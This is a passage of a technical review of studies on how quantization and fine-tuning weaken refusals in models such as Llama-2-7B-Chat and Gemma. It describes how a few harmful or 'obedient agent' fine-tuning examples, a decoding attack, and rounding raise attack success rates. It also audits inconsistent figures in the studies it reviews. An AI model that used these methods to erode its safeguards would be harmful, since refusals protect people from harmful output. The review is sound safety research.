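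Llama-2-7B-Chat could be unusually fragile, but the 0.3% baseline more likely comes from an easier test than the quantized models' scores, perhaps one with a different system prompt. If so, every loss measured from 0.3% would be too large. The comparison between methods would still hold, because it doesn't use the baseline.

### Where the paper's text and tables differ

Several figures in Chen and colleagues' discussion don't match their tables:

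| Result | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with 4-bit AWQ at temperature 0.95 | 42.4% | 37.1% |
| Largest rise from AWQ on Llama under the attack | 7.3 points | 17.3 points |
| Gemma, AQLM, harmful text | 67.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama, LLM-QAT, harmful text | 83.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemma, LLM-QAT, harmful text | 67.5% | 52.9% |

The 42.4% in the discussion is from the top-p 0.7 setting, but the text compares it with the original model's score at temperature 0.95. That gives a rise of 12.6 points, which is not the rise at either setting.

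One of the other differences between the body text and the tables changes which method ranks as safer. In the tables, LLM-QAT is safer than AQLM after training on harmful text, with 71.2% against 77.4% for Llama. The body text gives 83.7% for LLM-QAT, which would make it less safe than AQLM. The tables are probably right, because the 71.2% appears in two of them.

A smaller problem is that the discussion of bit width places the steepest increase in harmful compliance between 4 and 3 bits, with slower growth after that. AWQ and QLoRA follow this pattern, but AQLM and LLM-QAT lose more safety between 3 and 2 bits.

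The listed model sizes can't be right either. The 4-bit sizes are the same for Llama and Gemma (2.8 GB with AQLM or QLoRA, 3.5 GB with LLM-QAT), although the 16-bit Gemma is over a third larger than the 16-bit Llama. Size matters here because one method could keep more safety just by using more memory. If the Llama sizes are correct, the LLM-QAT model used 25% more memory than the QLoRA model.

Small differences between the other methods therefore deserve little weight. But none of this suggests that the tables are wrong about QLoRA, whose rate on harmless text is close to 42% wherever the paper reports it for Llama.

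### QLoRA and LLM-QAT give different answers

The ranking depends on which method represents quantization-aware training. Each number in this table is a quantization-aware method's attack success rate minus a post-training method's, at 4 bits with harmless text. A positive number means the quantization-aware method was less safe. The Llama column uses AWQ's score under default decoding. For Gemma, Chen and colleagues report AWQ's score only under the attack, but the attack hardly affected the original Gemma, so the error from using that score should be small.

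| Comparison | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT minus AWQ | −0.5 | +2.8 |
| LLM-QAT minus AQLM | −1.6 | −4.6 |
| QLoRA minus AWQ | +24.9 | +21.5 |
| QLoRA minus AQLM | +23.8 | +14.1 |

When LLM-QAT represents quantization-aware training, all four differences from post-training quantization are within the margin of about 5 points and go in both directions, so the two methods are indistinguishable in safety. When QLoRA is used instead, quantization-aware training is clearly less safe on both models.

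Chen and colleagues use only LLM-QAT's results to summarize the damage for the whole group of methods. When introducing their repair method, they state that training on harmless text raised the attack success rate by 16.6 points for Llama and by up to 11.5 points for Gemma. Those are the increases for LLM-QAT, while those for QLoRA were 42.0 and 30.2 points.

#### Why QLoRA did worse

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how many parameters each method trains. They think LLM-QAT keeps more of the original model's abilities because it can adapt all of the weights, while QLoRA adapts fewer and gives up safety for utility. The utility scores don't fit this explanation well. At 4 bits, QLoRA had the lowest score of the four methods on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, for both models, even though it lost the most safety.

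The paper contains a better clue. Its appendix gives an attack success rate of 23.9% for plain NF4, the 4-bit format that QLoRA uses for its frozen base. If that test used the same Llama model and conditions, QLoRA's rise from 0.3% to 42.3% divides into two steps:

- rounding to NF4, without training: 23.6 points
- training the adapters on harmless text: 18.4 points

Plain NF4 was therefore less safe than AWQ at 17.4%, even before any training. On this reading, more than half of QLoRA's loss comes from ordinary post-training quantization. The doubts about the 0.3% baseline apply to the first step but not the second, so the first step's share may be too high.

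The scores at different bit widths also suggest that training is the main cause. QLoRA's compliance rate barely changed between 8 bits (41.7%) and 4 bits (42.3%). If rounding were the main cause, the rate should have been noticeably lower at 8 bits. Precision clearly matters below 4 bits, where the rates were 67.3% and 82.0%, though phrase matching may have counted some gibberish as compliance at 2 bits.

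The safety losses from rounding and training may also compound. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that quantized models lose substantially more safety during fine-tuning than full-precision ones. It attributes this to quantization errors, which shift the model's safety at the start and then distort the path training takes. That would fit a QLoRA variant that starts from a weakened base and gets worse, but it does not explain why LLM-QAT, which also trains under low precision, ended up level with AWQ on safety.

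The amount of training, the learning rate, or the way each method was set up could explain that. The paper lists one learning rate and one adapter rank for fine-tuning in general and doesn't give separate settings for LLM-QAT. The missing full-precision control for harmless text would have shown how much that text affected safety without quantization.

### What remains of the disagreement

Both studies found QLoRA less safe than post-training quantization, and they disagree only about the other kind of quantization-aware training. Kharinaev and colleagues found STE variants less safe than post-training ones, while Chen and colleagues' tables show LLM-QAT as safe as post-training methods. These results can both be correct. The STE variants and LLM-QAT handle rounding in the same way, but the STE variants may have been trained on different text, toward a different target or for longer. A long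 run on a general instruction dataset could weaken refusals far more than a short run on ten harmless conversations.

The tests differ too. AdvBench consists of blunt instructions to do something harmful, and Chen and colleagues' main score relies on matching phrases in the reply. OpenSafetyMini has a broader set of questions, and a safe answer to some of them is a helpful one that steers the person away from harm. Training might preserve a model's refusals of blunt requests but worsen its answers to subtler questions. Chen and colleagues also used different models, Llama-2 and Gemma, from the Llama-3.1 and Mistral named in the February version by Kharinaev and colleagues.

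The two studies also compared quantization-aware training with different sets of post-training methods. Both tested AQLM, but Kharinaev and colleagues' February results for it are at 2 bits, while Chen and colleagues' main ones are at 4 and 8. Both also tested AWQ, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safe replies by 3.6 points in one study and Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals by about 17 points in the other. Given how much AWQ's measured loss differs between the studies, some disagreement about quantization-aware training is to be expected.

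### How later papers cite the two studies

Later papers present these results as a general rule. Le cites Kharinaev and colleagues for the claim that quantization-aware training is more prone to safety loss than post-training quantization. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* credits the same claim to both studies and adds that prior work consistently finds that quantization-aware training reduces safety, while the results for post-training quantization are inconclusive.

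That is the opposite of Chen and colleagues' stated conclusion. It matches their QLoRA scores, so whoever wrote the citation may have looked at the tables. But it doesn't match their LLM-QAT scores, and neither citing paper mentions the difference between the two methods.

These citations add no new evidence, because Le's experiment did not compare the two routes and the work on critical weight protection evaluated only post-training methods. When two later papers repeat a result, it can look well replicated even though only the original groups have measured it.

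Chen and colleagues' literature survey contains a similar error. It describes *HarmLevelBench* as a test of one post-training and one quantization-aware method, but Kharinaev and colleagues list its methods as AWQ and GPTQ, which are both post-training. A reader relying on the survey would wrongly count *HarmLevelBench* as a third study comparing the two routes.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety* supports the rule by pointing out that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. That reason applies to any further training, at any precision. If it holds, a QLoRA model would lose some safety, and so would a full-precision model trained on the same conversations.

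## Catastrophic forgetting: whether the added training erases refusals

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network loses a skill it learned earlier because it trains on new data that doesn't exercise that skill. It would explain why quantization-aware training might reduce safety more than post-training quantization, which involves little or no training.

People have repeated forgetting as an explanation for safety loss more often than they have tested it. Le suggests that forgetting and lost precision in critical weights may together account for the poor safety of the QLoRA and STE variants, but Le's experiment tests neither cause. Le makes this suggestion right after summarizing the results of Kharinaev and colleagues, so a reader could mistake it for theirs. The abstract of their revised paper gives no cause. In their February version, they consider a different idea, that quantized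 models become less safe as their general performance gets worse.

### What has to be true

The forgetting hypothesis has three premises:

- The model learned to refuse late, in a short stage after pretraining.
- The text used for quantization-aware training contains few requests that call for a refusal.
- Training on that text changes weights that refusals depend on.

There is good evidence that models learn refusals late and shallowly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys earlier findings that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a sparse set of weights. It also describes an "elasticity" effect, in which further training quickly pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour because the pretraining data far outweighed the safety data.

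The missing refusals matter because of what fine-tuning optimizes. Given system prompts sᵢ, user messages uᵢ and target replies aᵢ, it looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

If no uᵢ is a harmful request, the sum doesn't depend on how the model answers harmful requests. Two changes to the model that fit the target replies equally well have the same loss, even if one of them removes every refusal.

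A toy model shows how training on harmless text could weaken refusals. In it, the probability of refusing a request is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = a + b·h, and h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for an ordinary one. With a = −3 and b = 5, the model refuses 5% of ordinary requests and 88% of harmful ones. If the model is then trained on ordinary conversations in which the assistant always answers, h is always 0, so b gets no gradient and stays at 5. But a falls, because a lower a makes answering more likely. When a reaches −5.5, the model refuses 0.4% of ordinary requests and only 38% of harmful ones.

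The toy model still distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary ones as sharply as before, since b hasn't changed. Real models may also lose some of that distinction. *Q-realign* (2026) compares activations before and after fine-tuning and reports that fine-tuning weakens the separation in meaning that alignment relies on.

The gradient on *a* equals the probability of refusing an ordinary request, which drops from 4.7% to 0.4% in this example. Further training on the same kind of text would therefore barely change *a*, and the damage would level off.

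### Forgetting is different from learning to comply

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how fine-tuning on different kinds of text affects a model's safety without quantization. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

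| Training text | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful replies, 5 epochs | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 10 "absolutely obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 68.2% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca (general instructions), 1 epoch | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (general instructions), 1 epoch | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images), 1 epoch | 0% → 18.8% | – |

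The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training.

Ten harmful examples did far more damage than tens of thousands of harmless ones. For Llama, the harmful training took only five gradient steps, while one epoch of Alpaca takes about 400. "Forgetting" describes this poorly, because the harmful examples directly train the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The model then also complies with harmful requests that were not in its training examples.

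The obedience examples work similarly, training the model to begin its replies by agreeing to whatever the user wants. The system prompt used with them did not jailbreak the original models and often made them refuse.

When Chen and colleagues trained quantized models on harmful text or text that teaches obedience, they mostly measured how well a low-precision model learns to comply. Only their results with harmless text are direct evidence about forgetting.

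*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that training on unusual but harmless examples from ordinary datasets easily broke a model's safety. A random sample of conversations may include a few such examples, and a filter for toxic language wouldn't catch them.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage from harmless text: forgetting, and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. These are hard to tell apart. In the toy model, the same fall in *a* makes the model more helpful and removes the refusals.

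### The same text at full precision

If added training erases refusals, then training a full-precision model on the same text should do about as much damage as quantization-aware training. Qi and colleagues' results show that training on harmless text can cause such damage without any rounding. After one epoch of Alpaca, Llama gave the most harmful kind of reply to 53 of 330 requests, up from 1, a far larger increase than chance would produce. They followed Meta's recommended settings, so careless training wasn't the cause.

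If models lose refusals because the added training text lacks them, mixing in safety examples should reduce the loss. In one test, adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. This gives the explanation some support, but 1,000 examples did no better (22.1%), and both rates remained well above the 5.5% measured before the training.

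Refusals consistently weakened more for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other kinds, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well, though a bias in the pretraining text could have the same effect. This pattern could help identify forgetting in a quantized model. Forgetting would be the likelier cause if quantization-aware training weakened refusals in the same categories as full-precision training on the same text, while plain rounding weakened them in others.

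The size of the loss is also roughly consistent with forgetting. Training on harmless text raised Llama's rate by 12 to 19 points in Qi and colleagues' tests, and the earlier estimate for QLoRA's training step in Chen and colleagues' tests was 18.4 points. But the two sets of tests used different prompts, scoring methods and training texts, so the close match may be a coincidence.

#### A control that seems to come from another study

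Chen and colleagues' missing full-precision control for harmless text could have settled this.

Chen and colleagues do give full-precision Llama figures for the other two kinds of text, and these appear to come from Qi and colleagues. Both papers give 54.2%, 72.1% and 68.2% after 3, 5 and 10 epochs on the obedience examples. For 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, Qi and colleagues report 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0%, and Chen and colleagues list the same numbers with the last two swapped.

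Qi and colleagues took their harmful examples from a different collection and tested on their own 330 requests. The earlier split of Llama's safety loss into a data effect and a quantization effect probably subtracts one study's result from another's, so it is unreliable. The Gemma figures don't appear in Qi and colleagues' paper and may be a proper control.

Even the 0.3% baseline for the original Llama could have been taken from another source, since one request in 330 is 0.3%. That would support the earlier suspicion that the baseline came from an easier test.

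### Bit width

A second prediction can be tested without the missing control. If the added training causes most of the safety loss, an 8-bit and a 4-bit variant trained on the same text should be about equally unsafe, even though the 4-bit rounding step is sixteen times coarser.

QLoRA's results fit the forgetting explanation well. After harmless training, its rates on Llama were almost equal at 8 bits (41.7%) and 4 bits (42.3%), and its rates on Gemma were 37.1% and 39.4%. With AWQ, which involves no training, the rate did depend on precision, rising on Llama from 10.5% at 8 bits to 17.4% at 4 bits.

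Another possible reason for the flat result is that the adapters corrected some of the 4-bit base's rounding errors. That could explain why the 4-bit and 8-bit rates are equal, but not why they are so high. QLoRA's 8-bit rate is about 22 points above even that of LLM.int8(), the less safe of the two untrained 8-bit methods at 19.2%, and rounding can't easily account for that gap.

The prediction fails below 4 bits. QLoRA's rate on Llama climbed to 82.0% at 2 bits with the same training text, so the lower precision must somehow have added the extra 40 points. AWQ's rate rose by only 21 points over the same range, so coarse rounding seems to do more harm when training follows it. However, gibberish outputs that were not screened out may inflate the 2-bit scores.

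The forgetting hypothesis has a harder time explaining the LLM-QAT result. LLM-QAT used the same harmless conversations for training as QLoRA, yet the resulting model was about as safe as AWQ's at 4 bits. Forgetting can explain the gap between QLoRA and LLM-QAT only if LLM-QAT's training was somehow less disruptive.

### The amount of training

Forgetting should also get worse with more training, at least until it levels off. The evidence for this depends on what "more" means.

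Training Llama on Alpaca for more epochs did not necessarily make it more harmful. Qi and colleagues think that the model began to overfit, which made it worse at answering requests, including harmful ones. The levelling-off in the toy model is another possible reason.

Qi and colleagues found that raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cutting the batch size (the number of examples averaged in each step) from 128 to between 16 and 64 usually increased the harmfulness rate. Smaller batches also mean more steps per epoch, so part of their effect may come from the extra training.

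Better training settings can prevent much of the loss. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* tested Llama models on Dolly, Alpaca and a third instruction dataset, ORCA. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5%, measured by keyword matching, with no loss of usefulness. The paper also proposes keeping a running average of the weights during training, which changes more slowly than the weights themselves and stays closer to the original model. If a few settings can make this much difference, a comparison between quantization-aware training and post-training quantization depends heavily on how carefully someone tuned the training.

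The small amount of training also casts doubt on QLoRA's result. One epoch on Chen and colleagues' ten harmless conversations is at most ten steps, and they list a learning rate of 0.000005. If they used Adam, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, each step would have moved each trained parameter by roughly the learning rate, so none would have moved by much more than 0.00005 in total. Qi and colleagues' five steps on harmful text could move each weight about five times as far.

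If the QLoRA run used only ten harmless conversations, forgetting probably doesn't explain the 18-point loss of refusals. Forgetting is a plausible cause if the run used the much larger UltraChat collection that the paper names elsewhere. The system prompt telling trained models to always carry out instructions is unlikely to explain the loss on its own, because LLM-QAT was tested with the same prompt and did much better.

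### Fine-tuning a model that is already quantized

Forgetting and rounding may not be separate causes of safety loss. A quantized model could forget refusals faster than a full-precision one, in which case part of the damage attributed to training would be due to quantization.

Le's experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat is the most direct test of this, because it used the same mix of harmful examples and dialogue summaries for both precisions. ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, measures how well each model learned the harmless task. SafeLoRA and SPLoRA are methods for removing unsafe changes from an adapter.

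| Base model | Adapter | Attack success rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | LoRA | 89.42% | 41.23 |
| | SafeLoRA | 0.19% | 45.20 |
| | SPLoRA | 0.38% | 42.74 |
| GPTQ | LoRA | 83.65% | 44.39 |
| | SafeLoRA | 0.19% | 44.07 |
| | SPLoRA | 0% | 42.88 |

With ordinary LoRA, the quantized model was slightly safer, giving 435 harmful replies out of 520 compared with 465 for the unquantized model. The gap of 5.8 percentage points is larger than the sampling margin of about 4, but it could still come from the random seed, since Fraser and colleagues saw a 9-point range between runs of one method. GPT-4's average harmfulness scores were almost the same, at 4.82 and 4.80 out of 5. Learning less from the training text does not seem to explain the gap, since the quantized model's summaries scored better.

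The result is weak evidence about harmless training, because the 100 harmful examples teach compliance directly. After fine-tuning, both versions of the model complied with more than four in five requests, so quantization could not have raised compliance much further. Le tested only one model and doesn't report how the GPTQ version behaved before fine-tuning. Le lists Alpaca among the datasets but publishes results only for the mix of summaries and harmful examples.

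The SafeLoRA rows better show where the damage was. SafeLoRA compares an aligned model with its pretrained base to find the directions in which alignment moved the weights. It then projects the adapter's changes onto those directions, guided by the similarity between the original and projected changes. SPLoRA uses a different measure of similarity and can also prune parts of the adapter. Neither method changes the base model, yet with SafeLoRA the GPTQ version fulfilled only one request in 520. Most of the damage must therefore have been in the adapter, and the rounded weights could still support refusals. SafeLoRA also hardly affected the summaries, so in this case the model could learn the new task without losing its refusals.

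#### The case that quantized models are more vulnerable

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Le's comparison. From interpretability analyses, which examine a model's internal workings, it concludes that quantization error causes the safety loss in two stages.

The "initial safety shift" happens before any training. Rounding replaces the weights W with W + E, where E is the rounding error, and the rounded model may already be closer to complying with harmful requests. Suppose rounding lowers the toy model's m for harmful requests from 2 to 1, which reduces refusals from 88% to 73%. If training then lowers m by 2.5, as before, refusals end at 18%, compared with 38% without the initial shift.

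The "distorted optimization path" concerns the training itself. The software calculates each gradient at the rounded weights instead of the original ones. For small errors,

∇L(W + E) ≈ ∇L(W) + H·E,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L. The term H·E is a bias in the update. In QLoRA the base stays frozen, so E is the same at every step, and the bias can build up instead of averaging out. This is a simple way to see how a path could be distorted; it doesn't show that the distortion has to reduce safety. A bias could also push the weights in a harmless direction, or towards more refusals.

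Chen and colleagues' Gemma results suggest how this paper and Le could both be right. They compare full-precision and 4-bit models after increasing amounts of harmful or obedience training:

| Training | Full precision | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | QLoRA minus full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 42.3% | 52.9% | 61.3% | +19.0 |
| 50 harmful examples | 68.9% | 74.2% | 70.7% | +1.8 |
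| 100 harmful examples | 70.0% | 75.9% | 70.9% | +0.9 |
| Obedience examples, 3 epochs | 38.5% | 45.3% | 61.4% | +22.9 |
| Obedience examples, 5 epochs | 57.9% | 66.5% | 70.9% | +13.0 |
| Obedience examples, 10 epochs | 59.1% | 68.4% | 68.6% | +9.5 |

QLoRA was much less safe than full-precision training after a small amount of bad text, but the gap nearly disappeared with 50 harmful examples. This pattern would appear if QLoRA models started out closer to compliance, because that difference stops mattering once every model has learned to comply. Le used 100 harmful examples, a number at which the Gemma models show almost no gap either. LLM-QAT fits this pattern less well, since its gap on the obedience examples grew slightly, from 6.8 to 9.3 points.

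Training on harmless text damages refusals much less than training on any of these datasets, so any earlier weakening from rounding could matter more in that case. If it does, some of what looks like forgetting in QLoRA is a delayed effect of rounding, and better training settings alone wouldn't remove it.

#### What a successful repair can prove

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* also proposes a repair called ExSQF (Explicit-Safety Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning), which addresses each stage of the damage. To counter the initial shift, it sets the adapter's starting values using the quantization error and a projection based on a safety matrix. LoftQ also starts its adapter from the quantization error, but doesn't account for safety. After training, ExSQF refines the model to correct for the distorted path. The abstract reports that ExSQF restores safety better than existing methods,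 including a safety-aware method for full-precision models, while preserving task performance. It gives no attack success rates and doesn't name the models or training text, so the size of the quantization effect is unclear.

Good results from ExSQF would not prove that quantization error caused the damage. SafeLoRA also relies on a safety projection, and in Le's experiment it worked just as well on the full-precision model, which has no quantization error to correct. Running ExSQF with and without the quantization error in its starting values could test the explanation. If the error is the cause, leaving it out should make the repaired model noticeably less safe.

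## Loss of precision: critical weights and small alignment changes

Forgetting can't explain why some models refuse less after plain rounding, which involves no training. Under two other hypotheses, the rounding itself causes the loss, so they apply to both post-training quantization and quantization-aware training. The first is that refusals depend on a small number of weights, and rounding those weights makes the model refuse less. The second is that refusal training moved the weights by less than a rounding step, so rounding undoes it and the model returns to its pretrained behavior.

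Neither hypothesis has strong support. The tests of the first lack a random control, and the second conflicts with simple arithmetic except in special cases.

### How researchers look for critical weights

The SNIP score ranks weights by how much a model's replies depend on them. It comes from research on pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. For a prompt x and a reply y, the loss is L = −log p(y | x), and the score of a weight w is

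I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|,

averaged over many examples. Deleting a weight changes it by −w, which changes the loss by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so the score estimates the effect of deleting that weight. If the replies are refusals, a high score marks a weight that the model needs in order to refuse.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that safety-critical weights are sparse. They used pruning scores to look for weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues also assume sparsity, but one of the papers they cite for it, the fine-tuning study by Qi and colleagues, retrained all of the weights and didn't single out a critical few.

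A score designed for deletion can mislead when the weights are only going to be rounded. This example uses a rounding step of 0.1:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| SNIP score | 0.072 | 0.030 |
| Value after rounding | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Rounding error | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Estimated effect of rounding on the loss | 0.002 | 0.020 |

SNIP would protect weight A before weight B, even though rounding B changes the loss ten times as much. SNIP gives large weights high scores because deleting them would be a large change, but rounding moves large and small weights by similar amounts.

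In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that introduced LLM-QAT, found a mismatch of this kind in a real model. They disturbed or quantized one layer at a time, measured how much safety suffered, and compared the results with each layer's SNIP score. The pattern of safety loss across layers differed from the pattern of SNIP scores, and also from that of WANDA, another pruning score.

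The choice of examples also affects which weights are identified as safety-critical. Chen and colleagues describe using a cleaned version of Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, to find them. Their formula has no term for a weight's importance to ordinary replies, so some of the weights it identifies may be important for everything the model does rather than for safety in particular.

### Keeping the critical weights at 16 bits

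If a model's refusals depend on a few weights, storing those weights precisely should prevent the safety loss. Chen and colleagues tested this using the ranking step of their repair method, Q-resafe, without its training step. They ranked the weights of the original models, kept the top-ranked ones at 16 bits and quantized the rest to 4 bits. QUIK does something similar for weights that multiply unusually large activations.

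The variant with protected weights was tested with the same decoding attack as the AWQ variant. At a temperature of 0.95, the unquantized Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 29.8% of harmful requests, the AWQ variant 37.1%, and the protected variant 30.6%. Averaged over all six decoding settings, AWQ raised Llama's rate by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the protected variant. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the increases were 6.2 and 0.6 points.

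The difference at temperature 0.95 barely exceeds the margin of error for 520 prompts, about 5.7 points. But at four of the other five settings, the protected Llama was 12 to 17 points safer than the AWQ variant, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result.

It is less clear that the result supports sparsity. Chen and colleagues don't state what share of the weights they kept at 16 bits in this test, but their default is 60%, which is hardly a few. If they used the default, the average weight took

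0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits.

That is more than an ordinary 8-bit variant uses, and 8-bit variants barely changed in Kaya's and Kadadekar's tests. Calling the protected model "4-bit" would therefore be misleading.

The helpfulness scores are mixed evidence about the share of weights kept at full precision. Keeping most of them at full precision should restore a model's general abilities as well as its refusals. Gemma's AlpacaEval score did recover, from 65.40 with AWQ to 66.44, close to the original 66.53. Llama's rose only from 69.42 to 69.56, well short of the original 71.37. Llama's result would fit a protected set that was small or specific to safety, but another table in the paper gives its 4-bit AWQ score as 68.37, so the comparison is shaky.

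The protected 8-bit Llama fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the unquantized model at all six settings, by as much as 4.4 points. Restoring precision should return a model to its original behaviour, not make it safer. Each difference is within the margin of error, and all six settings share the same model and prompts, so the apparent safety gain could be noise. If it is, small differences between the protected 4-bit model and the original are noise too.

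### The missing random control

Chen and colleagues don't report a test that kept an equally large random set of weights at 16 bits. Without one, we can't tell whether the choice of weights mattered or whether keeping any large share of the model at 16 bits would have worked as well.

To see what a random set should do, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on refusals for weight i, and eᵢ that weight's rounding error. For small errors, rounding changes the loss by about

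Σ eᵢgᵢ.

If the errors are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the variance of this sum is σ² Σ gᵢ². Keeping a weight at 16 bits sets its error to zero, so protecting a set of weights removes that set's share of Σ gᵢ². A random 60% of the weights holds about 60% of the total, but if safety is sparse, the few percent with the largest gᵢ² should hold nearly all of it. The hypothesis therefore predicts that protecting those weights reduces the variance much more than protecting a random set of the same size.

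Protecting a random 60% of weights should remove, on average, about 60% of the change caused by any given set of rounding errors. If the attack success rate rose in proportion to that change, a random set would have cut AWQ's 11.8-point increase on Llama to about 4.7 points. The chosen set cut it to 0.4, which suggests that the ranking helped.

But the rate may not rise in proportion. A model might keep refusing until the errors reach some threshold, then quickly stop refusing as they grow. In that case, removing any 60% of the errors could restore nearly all of the refusals, so a random set would look just as good.

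### Critical Weight Protection in three languages

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* uses a better-targeted score. For each weight θ it calculates

SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_gen(θ),

where each I is the average squared gradient of a loss. I_safe comes from the harmful requests in AdvBench and I_gen from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, with 128 examples from each. Subtracting I_gen lowers the rank of weights that matter for everything. The squared gradient also leaves out the weight's size, which suits rounding better than SNIP does.

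The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and quantizes the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The paper tests it with 315 unsafe prompts in each of three languages, running each prompt three times. A model judge labels each reply safe, unsafe or invalid, which means incoherent or irrelevant. These are the shares labelled safe:

| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
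|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

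AWQ lowered the safe share more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Llama was already poor at Korean, and AWQ made it worse. Its safe share in Korean fell because invalid replies rose from 58.1% to 67.6%, while the unsafe share also fell, from 26.3% to 22.4%.

The protected variants' results are harder to explain, because eight of the nine scored higher than the original models. The protected Llama variant's share of safe responses in Korean was 66.1%, more than four times that of the unquantized model. To score that high, it must have replied coherently to many Korean prompts that the original answered with nonsense, but storing weights more precisely can't make a model better at Korean than the original.

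Some other difference between the runs, such as the prompt format or the generation settings, seems a more likely cause. The protected Llama also scored higher than the original on AlpacaEval (74.4% against 66.8%), which also suggests such a difference. A copying error is possible too, since the protected Llama and the protected Qwen have the same Arabic score to three decimal places (89.101%).

#### What the controls show

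*Preserving Fairness and Safety* compares its method with SNIP at three set sizes, using Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives attack success rates on two English sets of harmful requests, Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI:

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Do-Not-Answer, SafeScore method | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP | HEx-PHI, SafeScore method | HEx-PHI, SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain AWQ) | 6.0% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
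| 20% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| All (original model) | 6.1% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

AWQ had not made this model less safe, so there was no safety loss to reverse. If protection worked by restoring precision, the middle rows should fall between the first and the last, but nearly all of them are lower than both. The paper presents these results as favouring its own method, but SNIP did better on Do-Not-Answer at every size. The largest difference in the HEx-PHI columns is only nine of 300 prompts.

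Gemma on Do-Not-Answer is a fairer test because AWQ did some harm there. The rate rose from 5.4% to 8.0%, and protecting 60% of the weights brought it back to 6.6%. That removed 56% of the increase, about what protecting a random 60% would remove if the harm is proportional to the errors.

The other control inverts the fairness score, so it protects the weights most important for general text and least important for fairness. The model scored worse on fairness than plain AWQ, even though 60% of its weights were at full precision. This is good evidence that the choice of weights matters for fairness. It also shows that storing more weights precisely can make a model worse, because rounding errors can partly cancel each other and removing some of them can increase the total error. No one has run the same test for refusals.

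### Alignment changes smaller than a rounding step

If refusal training changes a weight by less than a rounding step, the old and new values will often round to the same number. The quantized model may therefore seem certain to behave like the pretrained one.

Suppose refusal training raises a weight by d, which is smaller than the rounding step s. The rounded value changes only if the weight crosses a midpoint between two allowed values. Midpoints are s apart, so if the weights are spread evenly over the grid, a fraction d/s of them will cross one. Each of those jumps by a full step. The average change after rounding is

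(d/s) · s = d,

the same as before rounding. The variance of the change is

(d/s) · s² − d² = d(s − d).

Five evenly spaced weights show this with s = 0.02 and d = 0.004:

| Pretrained weight | After refusal training | Pretrained, rounded | After refusal training, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.113 | 0.117 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
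| 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

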